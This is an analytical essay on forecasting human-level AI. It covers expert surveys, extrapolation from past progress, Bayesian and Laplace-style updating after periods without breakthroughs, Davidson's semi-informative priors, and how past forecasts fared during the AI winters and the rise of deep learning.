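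Veterans and newcomers can disagree this much even if both describe the same history correctly. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance to human ability from 1996 to 2011, and another 10% from 2011 to 2016. A researcher who started in 1996 has seen it cover 15% in 20 years, which implies 113 more years at that rate. One who started in 2011 has seen it cover 10 of the remaining 95 percentage points in five years, which implies only 43 more. AI Impacts notes that newcomers may also overrate recent work. The survey can't show which explanation matters more.

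The choice of subfields matters too. The 2016 survey covered only machine learning, which was then the fastest-advancing part of AI, and left out areas such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. Even within machine learning, the answers of respondents who named the whole field implied a wait of 32 years, while those of respondents who named a narrower area, such as robotics, implied 44. This is odd, because machine learning as a whole could hardly reach human level before its parts did.

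The later date of the 2016 survey probably explains less by itself. The people Hanson asked about language and robotics in 2016 had noticed the recent acceleration, but they answered 10% and 5%, much like those he asked in 2012.

The wording also differed. The 2016 question defined the goal as human ability "at the tasks studied in this area", so a respondent could ignore older tasks that the field had abandoned by 2016. Hanson had tried to prevent this, but he asked people in person after publishing his own estimate, which may have encouraged them to agree with him.

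### What the extrapolation assumes about computing

A straight-line extrapolation assumes that each future 20-year period will bring as much progress as the last one. But computing power grew enormously in that period. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, near the middle of the estimates for AI chips and GPUs, it buys about 400 times as much after 20 years. Anyone who projects the same pace of progress for 372 years also assumes, at least implicitly, that this growth will continue.

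The result is absurd given how much compute would be available by 2392. At 35% a year, price-performance would rise more than 10⁴⁸-fold over 372 years. If spending grew with a world economy that expanded by 3.5% a year, it would rise several hundred thousand-fold. Together these would multiply the compute available for a training run by more than 10⁵³. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the largest run in 2392 would use more than 10⁷⁶ FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor, the highest of the six, is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Even with the slowest of the hardware estimates, 21% a year, that run would use about 10⁵⁹ FLOP.

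Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation, so it is very hard to believe that deliberate engineering would need this much. Assuming that computing power stops growing much sooner, as physical limits would require, does not help either, because the progress of 1992 to 2012 happened while computing power was growing quickly and so is no guide to the pace afterwards.

This argument refutes the figure of 372 years, but it doesn't show that Hanson's respondents misjudged what they had seen. Their percentages may not rise at a constant rate. For example, something that doubles every year takes 20 years to grow a millionfold. After almost 17 years it has reached a tenth of that size, and a straight-line extrapolation would predict another 150 years when the true wait is just over three.

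Someone could also reply that computing power was never the obstacle, and that researchers wouldn't know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited compute. The calculation doesn't count against that view. But the view would be hard for Hanson to hold, because he has suggested that better algorithms depend on faster computers.

The argument is weaker against the shorter estimates. On the same assumptions, a wait of 142 years implies a run of more than 10⁴³ FLOP, still above Cotra's evolution anchor. A wait of 36 years implies about 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches her lowest anchor and isn't absurd. The 36-year figure may be too short, because recent progress relied on rapidly growing budgets as well as cheaper chips, and budgets couldn't keep growing that fast for 36 years.

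### Dates decades away, progress that implied centuries

Before the larger survey, Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, pointed out that researchers seemed to contradict themselves. They put human-level AI 30 or 40 years away when asked for a date, but most of those Hanson asked about progress said their field had come 5% or 10% of the way there in 20 years, with little acceleration.

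Grace listed several possible explanations. People tend to be too optimistic when they think about a project directly, and more accurate when they extrapolate from past experience. Researchers might expect a few fast-moving subfields to be enough for human-level AI. They might describe steady exponential growth as "no acceleration", in which case the two answers wouldn't conflict. Hanson's sample might be unusual, or one or both of the questions might be so hard that the answers mean nothing.

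Hanson thinks the answers about progress deserve more trust. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he argued that a question about AI in general makes people think abstractly and neglect messy details, while a researcher who has spent 20 years on one set of problems knows all the obstacles that remain. He added the condition that the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar to those of the past.

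The larger surveys mostly remove the contradiction. In 2016, the median respondent who gave a date put even odds on human-level AI within 40 years, or by 2056, the same year that the answers about progress implied. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the answers about progress implied a median of 19 years, compared with 24 when researchers estimated the date directly. Their printed formula divides the years worked by the share of distance covered, but doesn't subtract the years already worked. If they used this formula, the remaining wait would be nearer 14 years, because the median respondent had worked in their area for five.

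This agreement suggests that Hanson's sample was unusual, but the contradiction may persist among researchers who have spent a long time in the field. In 2016, their answers about progress implied that human-level AI was more than a century away, and in 2023, how long people had worked in the field made no significant difference to when they expected it to arrive.

### The effect of the question

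Small changes in a question about dates can move the answer by decades. The 2023 survey asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. The survey asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time.

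Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to think about particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have reminded them of obstacles. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues also suggest that people may associate occupations with physical work, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them not to.

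The question's format affected the answers even when the event was the same. Researchers who chose the year by which the event would have a 50% chance of happening put that year 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the answers about tasks and occupations, with different statistical methods, and gets a median of 2073. That figure reasonably summarizes the responses, but averaging inconsistent answers doesn't make either more accurate.

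Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves because the wording stays nearly the same. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Researchers' timelines clearly shortened that year, whichever question better reflects what they believe.

### How the answers look in 2026

Natural language processing is a good test of the method. Claire Cardie, a specialist in the field, told Hanson in 2013 that it had come 20% of the way in 20 years, which implies human ability in about 2093. Henry Kautz answered 10% in 2016, which implies 2196. Both had reason to be cautious, since programs that analyse grammar had improved very slowly in the records Grace collected. Peter Norvig, another AI researcher, said in 2014 that speech recognition and translation had become usable, but the field still had far to go on deeper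 question answering.

The field has moved much faster since then. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the first models had basically reached human level on SimpleBench, a test of common sense with questions such as how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students score about 75%, and OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored about half that. One benchmark can't represent all of language, and Kirgis warns that some of the methods behind this progress, such as longer reasoning and repeated attempts, make models much more expensive to run. But even if models need several more years to match people at everything the field studied in 1993, the extrapolations to 2093 and 2196 will have been decades too late.

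AI has improved just as much at describing videos, a task that combines language and vision. The most impressive demonstration Hanson saw at the 2012 conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and 8% as describing an important event. General-purpose models now routinely describe videos.

Progress in robotics has probably stayed closer to the pessimistic answers. In 2023, researchers still gave machines only an even chance of being able to wire a new house within 17 years. But that is far less than the 2,000 years implied by the answer on robotic grasping, and the specialist who gave that answer had already noticed progress accelerating.

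The extrapolations for language failed largely because Hanson's condition did not hold. Researchers got new tools and far larger budgets, and one family of methods, large neural networks trained on huge datasets, improved many subfields at once. An average over separate subfields gives little warning of such a shared improvement. Success in one subfield also reveals little about the whole field. Two of Hanson's respondents said that programs for constraint satisfaction, a class of problems that includes SAT, had reached or passed human ability in the 1990s, and human-level AI did not follow. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of research areas has to reach human level before AI as a whole does.

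## What a period without breakthroughs implies in theory

After a period without breakthroughs, how far a forecaster should push back the expected date of human-level AI depends on what they believed beforehand. The period is evidence against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made a breakthrough likely during that time. Five years without one is strong evidence against the view that human-level AI was two years away at the start, but hardly any evidence against the view that it was forty years away.

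### How much five empty years should count

Take a forecaster who gives even odds to two hypotheses. On the fast one, the hazard rate is 20%, so human-level AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving each year until it comes. On the slow one, the hazard rate is 1%. Then five years pass without human-level AI. The chance of that was 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the fast hypothesis is true and 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the slow one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what happened and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

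P(fast | five empty years) = (0.5 × 0.33) / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.26

The probability of the fast hypothesis falls from 50% to 26%. The forecaster's hazard rate for the coming year, averaged over both hypotheses, falls from 10.5% to 5.9%. After ten years without a breakthrough, the probability of the fast hypothesis would be 11% and the average hazard rate would be 3.0%.

The same five years hardly distinguish between hypotheses that make similar predictions. If the fast hypothesis had a hazard rate of only 3%, its probability would fall from 50% to 47%. A lull can even support a hypothesis on which AI advances quickly. For example, the alternative to the 1% hypothesis could be that human-level AI is impossible for five years and then has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Five years without it would be certain under this alternative, so the alternative's probability would rise from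 50% to 51%.

Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) shows that keeping the odds of a breakthrough fixed after each period without one, as some people do, leads to a contradiction. In its example, someone thinks a button is equally likely to be one that makes a sound on half of all presses or one that never makes a sound. The chance of a sound on the first press is then 25%. If that person still says 25% after every silent press, the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%. But the person also gives a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, so the chance of hearing one can't be above 50%.

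### Laplace's rule and its first year

Real forecasters consider more than two possible hazard rates. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace allowed for every possible rate when he calculated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before any sunrises are observed, all values of that chance from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The probability is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession.

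To apply the rule to AI, Davidson treats each year since 1956 as a failed attempt to build human-level AI. Researchers founded the field that year at a conference at Dartmouth College. After n failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). At the end of 2020, after 64 failures, that chance was 1/66, or 1.5%, and the chance of success within the next 16 years was 20%.

Davidson thinks 20% is too high because the rule's starting point is implausible. The rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. If each attempt lasts a year, then by this rule the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of an attempt, which is arbitrary. It is 83% if each attempt lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

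His more general version replaces the starting value of 1/2 with a probability p that the forecaster chooses, called the first-trial probability. It also has a number v, for "virtual successes", which sets how firmly the forecaster holds on to the starting value. After n failures,

chance next year = 1/(1/p + n/v)

If p is 1/100, for example, 50 failures reduce the chance to 1/600 when v is 0.1, to 1/150 when v is 1, and to 1/105 when v is 10. Davidson finds the first of these reductions much too large and the last much too small, and mostly sets v to 1. The chance next year is then 1/(1/p + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is

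m/(1/p + n + m − 1)

The table uses this formula to show how much the failures matter for different values of p.

| First-year probability p | Chance within 16 years, before any failures | After 64 failures | After 69 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94.1% | 19.8% | 18.6% |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Davidson's preferred starting value is 1/300. With that value, 64 years of failure lower the 16-year forecast by less than one percentage point, and five more lower it from 4.22% to 4.17%. Even with Laplace's starting value, five more years make little difference after 64. Davidson concludes that failure so far can't justify a very low forecast. Anyone who gave human-level AI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have thought it extremely difficult before anyone had tried to build it.

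The result therefore depends mainly on p, for which the evidence is poor. Davidson listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median time of 75 years. Since a list of successes leaves out the failures, he took a 25% chance of success in a century as a conservative estimate, which gives a p of 1/300. Famous mathematical conjectures suggest about 1/170, because that is roughly the chance that mathematicians resolve an open one in a given year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts anything from 1/1000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the report, gives his first-trial probability as 4%, but that is the chance of success by 2036 when p is 1/300.)

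Long failure might also suggest that human-level AI is impossible. Davidson tested this by giving impossibility a 20% probability in 1956. By 2020, after 64 years without success, it had risen to only 23% if the alternative was a p of 1/300, but to 67% if the alternative was a p of 1/10. The second increase is larger because failure is stronger evidence of impossibility when success was expected sooner.

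### Counting researchers or computation instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as an attempt. He assumed that this total grows by 4.3% a year in a typical field and by 11% in AI, so one year of AI research counts as about 2.5 years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 failures, and the next 16 years become 40 new attempts. With p at 1/300, the formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%, twice the result for calendar years. Faster growth increases both past failures and future attempts, and in this case the extra attempts raise the probability more than the extra failures lower it.

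In a third version, each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run counts as an attempt. The table shows Davidson's estimates of the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2036.

| What counts as an attempt | Low p | Central p | High p | High p, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
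| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The compute version also changes how much time a lull counts for. By Davidson's figures, the compute of the largest run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020, about one every three and a half years. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 300 times his figure for GPT-3. That growth would have taken about nine years at the earlier pace, so if compute is the right measure of effort, the five years after 2020 count as about nine years of failures.

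In 2021, Davidson combined the three versions, with some weight on human-level AI being impossible, into an overall probability of 8% that it would be built by 2036, with plausible values from 1% to 18%. He intended this as a starting point that left out everything AI systems had learned to do. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had heard only about the time, researchers and compute spent on AI, and that nobody had yet built human-level AI.

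He also calculated that his 8% would fall to 4.6% if human-level AI had not arrived by 2025, which it had not. Most of this drop comes from losing five of the 16 years in which success could have come. In the calendar-year version with p at 1/300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 2.9%, and it would have fallen to 2.9% even if the forecaster had not lowered the hazard rate in response to those five years.

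### Whether there was a first attempt

All these calculations assume that each attempt has the same chance of success and that the first attempt can be dated. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* rejects both assumptions, arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention had practically no chance and that success became nearly inevitable once people understood the prerequisites well enough. On this view, the chance of success at the "first trial" has no clear meaning and is no guide to the chance at later ones.

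Another commenter replied with the example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials before carbonised cotton worked, and it would have worked just as well if he had tried it first. The critic answered that this search was only the last stage of developing the electric light. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one however many attempts they made, and by Edison's time others had been developing electric lighting for most of a century.

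Both descriptions fit the light bulb, but over different periods. Assuming a constant chance per attempt is reasonable once the prerequisites exist and inventors are searching among candidates. If AI research only recently reached that stage, most of the years since 1956 were like the Greek attempts and can't be used to estimate the present hazard rate. Davidson's framework can allow for this by counting years without success from a later date, such as 2000, around when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. This raises the chance of human-level AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8% if p is 1/300, but from 12% to 19% if p is 1/50.

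Davidson also tested models in which human-level AI needs several separate achievements. These models make success in the first years very unlikely, as the critic says it should be. But when he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, the chance by 2036 rose only from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. The number made so little difference because he didn't assume anything about how many achievements remained in 2020, so it was possible that only one was missing.

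Knowing how many achievements are still missing would matter much more. Under Laplace's rule, an achievement that researchers have sought without success for 64 years has a 20% chance of arriving in the next 16. If three independent achievements are missing, and researchers have sought each of them since 1956, the chance that all three arrive in those 16 years is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

### Missing steps and missing human-level AI

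A period without steps towards human-level AI could be much more informative about when it will arrive than the absence of human-level AI itself. Nearly everyone expected any given five years to pass without human-level AI, but a forecaster who thinks it is 20 years away should usually expect to see some progress in the next five.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, tried to forecast when researchers will have a clear path to human-level AI, which would happen before human-level AI itself arrives. In a passage that MIRI's *New Paper* quotes, they compare this to predicting when an aircraft will start taxiing to the runway instead of when it will take off. They used a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and follows from Laplace's rule when the hazard rate is unknown. In a simple version, an event that hasn't happened in t years has an even chance of taking at least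 t more. After 60 years without a clear path, the chance of one appearing in the next ten would be 10/70, or 14%. After 65 years it would be 13%, so five more years without one again make little difference, because the record is already long.

A forecaster with a more definite picture of the remaining steps would respond more strongly. Suppose human-level AI needs three more breakthroughs, which arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The forecaster doesn't know λ but has seen four breakthroughs in the past 20 years. A gamma distribution is the usual way to describe uncertainty about such a rate. Its two parameters here are the number of breakthroughs, a = 4, and the number of years, b = 20. Each new breakthrough adds one to a, and each additional year adds one to b.

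If λ were known, the average wait for three breakthroughs would be 3/λ. Averaged over the gamma distribution, it is

expected wait = 3 × b/(a − 1)

which gives 3 × 20/3, or 20 years. Four breakthroughs in 20 years may seem to imply 15 years for three more, but the true rate could be lower or higher than one every five years, and the slow possibilities add more years than the fast ones remove.

After five years without a breakthrough, b is 25 and the expected wait is 25 years. Counting from the start, the expected date has moved from year 20 to year 30. Five years of that delay are the time that has passed, and the other five come from learning that breakthroughs are probably rarer than they seemed.

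Suppose the forecaster had been out of touch for those five years and learned only that nobody had built human-level AI. One or two of the three breakthroughs might have happened by then. Averaging over the possibilities gives an expected wait of about 17 years, down from the original 20. Learning that no breakthroughs had happened would instead have lengthened the expected wait.

A lull also changes the forecast less when the record is longer. If the forecaster had seen 12 breakthroughs in 60 years, the same average rate, five empty years would lengthen the expected wait only from 16.4 to 17.7 years. The proportional increase doesn't depend on the forecaster's guess that three breakthroughs remain, because the lull is evidence about how fast breakthroughs come, not about how many are still needed. With four past breakthroughs in 20 years, five empty years lengthen the wait by a quarter whether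 three remain or ten.

### Thresholds and steady gains

If progress doesn't depend on rare breakthroughs, a period without them is much weaker evidence that human-level AI is far off. Human-level AI may mainly require a certain amount of effective compute. In that case, the years before developers reach that amount would pass without a breakthrough, even if they were close to reaching it.

Suppose effective compute in the largest training run is now 10²⁶ FLOP and grows tenfold a year. A forecaster thinks the requirement for human-level AI is equally likely to be anywhere from 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ FLOP on a logarithmic scale. Success is impossible in the first two years, so failure then provides no evidence. In the third year, the run covers one of the ten possible orders of magnitude, so the chance of success is 1/10. If it fails, nine are left, so the chance is 1/9 in the fourth year and, after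 another failure, 1/8 in the fifth. After five years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/7. The hazard rate has risen from zero to 14% during a lull, while under Laplace's rule it would have fallen every year. The expected wait has dropped from seven years to three and a half.

Cotra's biological anchors model has this structure, though her estimates cover a wider range. The largest training runs of 2025 were below the median requirement of her lowest anchor, so the absence of transformative AI by then was almost no evidence about which anchor was right. But if developers stopped increasing compute, the forecast date would immediately move later, because they would stop getting closer to the threshold. A forecaster who believes in a threshold should therefore watch compute growth more closely than the number of new ideas.

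Davidson acknowledges that his formula fails when success is nearly certain by some point. If a forecaster rules out success below 10²⁰ FLOP and is 90% confident of success by 10⁴⁰, the formula puts more than half the probability below 10²³. In such cases, he recommends spreading the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude.

Progress might also consist of many small gains. If training efficiency grows 57% a year, the rate Patel and Han measured, it rises almost tenfold in five years, even if no single change doubles it. An observer who counted only inventions that raised efficiency tenfold would record no progress in those five years.

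On this view, a flat efficiency curve would be a strong reason to change the forecast, but a lack of famous inventions is not. However, two or three flat years could easily go unnoticed in published results.

Most forecasters will give some weight to each of these models, and a lull also shifts the weights between them. In the breakthrough example, the chance of five years without a breakthrough is (20/25)⁴, or 41%. If a forecaster starts with equal weight on that model and on one in which the threshold is certainly more than five years away, the lull lowers the weight on the breakthrough model from 50% to 29%. The forecaster should then expect a longer wait under the breakthrough model but also rely less on that model.

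### What counts as a breakthrough

The calculation with λ requires counting breakthroughs, but observers disagree about what qualifies, and some advances only look important later. For example, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small models but seems to grow enormously with scale. Someone who compared small models in 2017 could reasonably have called the Transformer only a useful improvement.

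A delay in recognising breakthroughs makes recent years look emptier than they were. If recognition takes three years, then after five apparently quiet years the forecaster knows only that the first two were empty. In the example with three remaining breakthroughs, the expected date then moves from year 20 to between year 24 and year 25, instead of to year 30. A fair comparison with past periods would also judge them by what observers could see at the time, because a history written decades later includes advances that nobody noticed when they happened.

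Secrecy has a similar effect. If companies keep half of their breakthroughs secret, five years without a public breakthrough are only as informative about the underlying rate as two and a half years without any breakthroughs at all. The hidden breakthroughs would also have brought human-level AI closer. Developers publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders now have less reason to take a lack of public breakthroughs as evidence that there were none.

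The standard for a breakthrough can also change after the fact. Once a program plays chess or translates well, some observers decide that the task never required much intelligence. If they count an advance as a breakthrough only after it has led to human-level AI, they will see no breakthroughs before then, whether progress is fast or slow. Such a lull is equally likely under every hypothesis, so it isn't evidence for any of them. A forecaster can avoid this by writing down in advance what would count as a breakthrough, and applying the same standard to the years used to estimate the normal rate.

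Waiting for an unmistakable sign is risky for another reason. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on when to start work on making such AI safe, argues against waiting for an event that shows it is near. It repeats a comparison by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that people would start thinking about an alien landing today if they knew it was thirty years away. By the same reasoning, a lull that lengthens the expected wait from 20 to 25 years may barely change the case for preparing now.

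### Changes of mind that a forecaster can expect

Years without breakthroughs are normal in most of these models, so a good forecast already allows for them. The table shows what could happen over five years in the example with three remaining breakthroughs. The forecaster initially expects human-level AI in year 20.

| Breakthroughs in five years | Probability at the start | Expected date afterwards |
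|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | Year 30 |
| One | 33% | Year 17.5 |
| Two | 16% | Year 10 |
| Three or more | 10% | Already arrived, on average in year 3.4 |

The average of these dates, weighted by their probabilities, is year 20, and it must equal the forecaster's original estimate. If the average had been year 25, the forecaster would have known from the start that the estimate was too early and should have corrected it then. The most likely single outcome is a quiet period followed by a ten-year delay, but smaller chances of good news balance it.

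Someone who was sure that the next five years would pass without breakthroughs should therefore not push back their forecast date for human-level AI when that happens. Likewise, someone who fully expects next year's models to be better, and to be alarmed by them, has a reason to be more alarmed today.

The rule applies to the expected date and to the probability of arrival by a fixed year, but not to the number of years remaining. With a constant hazard rate of 2.3%, the median arrival date for human-level AI is always about 30 years away, so forecasters who followed Platt's law would be perfectly consistent. At the end of 2026, their probability that it arrives by the end of 2050 would be 43%. Another year without human-level AI would lower that to 41%, while its arrival during the year, which has a 2.3% chance, would raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel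 exactly.

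## How forecasts fared during and after quiet periods

Progress towards human-level AI has seemed to stop several times. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, general AI seemed stalled in the 2000s, and many people thought progress was slowing again in 2025. Few of the earlier forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check whether they revised their forecasts by the right amount. We do know what they thought AI lacked, how far some of them changed their predicted dates, and what happened next.

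### The funding cuts of the 1970s

Some of the first AI researchers expected human-level machines within a few decades. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their original sources and found that later writers had exaggerated some of them. The most extreme forecast, that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which got Alan Turing's first name wrong. The article attributed the forecast to Minsky, but he denied having said it.

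Disappointment built up over several years. In 1966, an advisory committee reported that machines could not translate general scientific text and would not do so soon, and the US government cancelled its funding for machine translation. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks, and funding for neural network research almost stopped. In 1973, a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US defence research agency, cut its spending on AI around the same time.

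Researchers thought the field was missing ideas. Programs that worked on carefully simplified problems had failed on larger ones. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, said in 1977 that further progress would need "conceptual breakthroughs" and might take five to 500 years. Some saw computing power as less of an obstacle. In 1961 Minsky had thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as that machine.

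Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer to predicting the approach that eventually worked. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and the role of any single component was hard to describe. Neural networks, which lost their funding after 1969, fit this description fairly well.

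The statistician I. J. Good made one of the few series of dated forecasts from those years. In 1962, Good guessed that machines would overtake people in 1978. By 1970 the guess was about 1994, give or take ten years. Over eight years, the date had moved 16 years later, and the expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24. Under a model based on rare breakthroughs, a forecast should move at close to this rate during a quiet period. In the earlier example with four breakthroughs in 20 years, five years without another moved the expected date ten years later.

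Most computer scientists had never shared the founders' optimism. In 1972, a year before Lighthill's report, 67 British and American researchers working in or near AI said when they expected computers with adult human intelligence. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected them within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists the median as 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that this was a longer wait than most later groups predicted. But 2022 passed without human-level AI, so the 59% in the first two groups were too optimistic. The next survey listed in *AI Timeline Surveys* dates from 2005, so none of those listed recorded how experts reacted to either collapse.

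Measurable progress continued during the quiet periods. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year across both collapses, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew by about 24% a year in the decade after 1975. Forecasters who concluded in the 1970s that human-level AI was decades away were right, though perhaps for the wrong reasons. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew at a steady rate between 1956 and 2020, Davidson's figures imply that the largest run of 1973 used about 13 orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-3. Researchers could learn very little from experiments at that scale about what neural networks would do with more compute.

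### The collapse of the late 1980s

Investment in AI recovered in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation put together computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, companies found that large expert systems were expensive to maintain, and investment fell again.

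AI researchers had worried about this in advance. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the height of the excitement, where Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high. That year, Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques and had become practical because hardware was cheaper, not because software had advanced.

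The collapse is a poor test of forecasts of human-level AI, because hardly anyone was making them. Muehlhauser found that the excitement was mostly about profitable tools for narrow tasks. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992 found only three, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain, and none had much to do with expert systems.

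In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI in 2010, but by 1999 he expected it in 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Slower hardware progress is unlikely to explain this 30-year shift, because in the decade after 1985 the computing power a dollar bought grew by about 110% a year, far faster than in the decade before.

During these years, researchers also made important advances that few people saw as steps towards human-level AI. A 1986 paper popularized backpropagation, now the standard way to train neural networks, and the LSTM followed in 1997. Someone counting breakthroughs in 1999 would probably have left out both.

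### The 2000s and the arrival of deep learning

By 2011, a computer had beaten the world chess champion, programs for logic and planning problems were improving every year, and the price-performance of GPUs was growing by about 39% a year. None of this seemed to bring general AI much closer. In about half of the answers Hanson collected from 2012 onwards, a field's estimated progress over 20 years was 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability. Some people thought AI needed mainly hard work and money, while others, such as the physicist David Deutsch, thought it needed unexpected new ideas.

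AlexNet appeared the same year Hanson started asking. It combined backpropagation, which was decades old, with graphics chips and a large collection of labelled photographs. All three existed in 2011, when the field still looked stalled.

Surveys taken after 2012 might be expected to give earlier dates for human-level AI. The table, drawn from AI Impacts' list, shows the year by which respondents as a group gave it a 50% chance of arriving.

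| Survey | Respondents | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 people at a conference on its effects | 2050 |
| 2011–2012 | 37 people in a series of online interviews | 2035 |
| 2012 | 43 people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 |
| 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | 2061 |
| 2018 | 164 people at three AI conferences | 2074 |
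| 2019 | 296 machine learning researchers | 2059 |
| 2022 | 461 machine learning researchers | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI researchers | 2047 |

The dates became later after the breakthrough, probably because different people were answering. Many respondents before 2013 worked on general AI or attended conferences about it, and AI Impacts expects such people to be unusually optimistic. From 2016, most respondents were ordinary machine learning researchers. The table therefore can't show how any group of experts changed its mind when deep learning arrived. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 are easier to compare, because they asked nearly the same questions of similar people. The date hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, but became 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that the progress of language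 models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts.

### How reliable the old predictions were

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, most of them from individuals. Experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no visible benefit. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against the popular theory that experts expect AI just in time to save their own lives.

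Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A cluster at 16 to 25 years is not by itself a mistake because, as with Platt's law, predicting the same wait in every decade can be consistent. The 15 failed predictions also couldn't include recent long-range ones, whose dates had not yet come. The similarity between experts and non-experts is harder to dismiss, though it could mean that the non-experts were repeating what experts had told them.

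The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a related collection and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. MIRI had paid for the original search, and many of the forecasters belonged to the same social circles as MIRI's founders. A search among machine learning researchers might have found a different pattern.

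In a later study of five famous predictions, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. The AI Futures Project makes a similar case for forecasts based on computing power. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their prediction looks far more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2005, but the date hasn't come yet, and people remember these two forecasts partly because they now look good.

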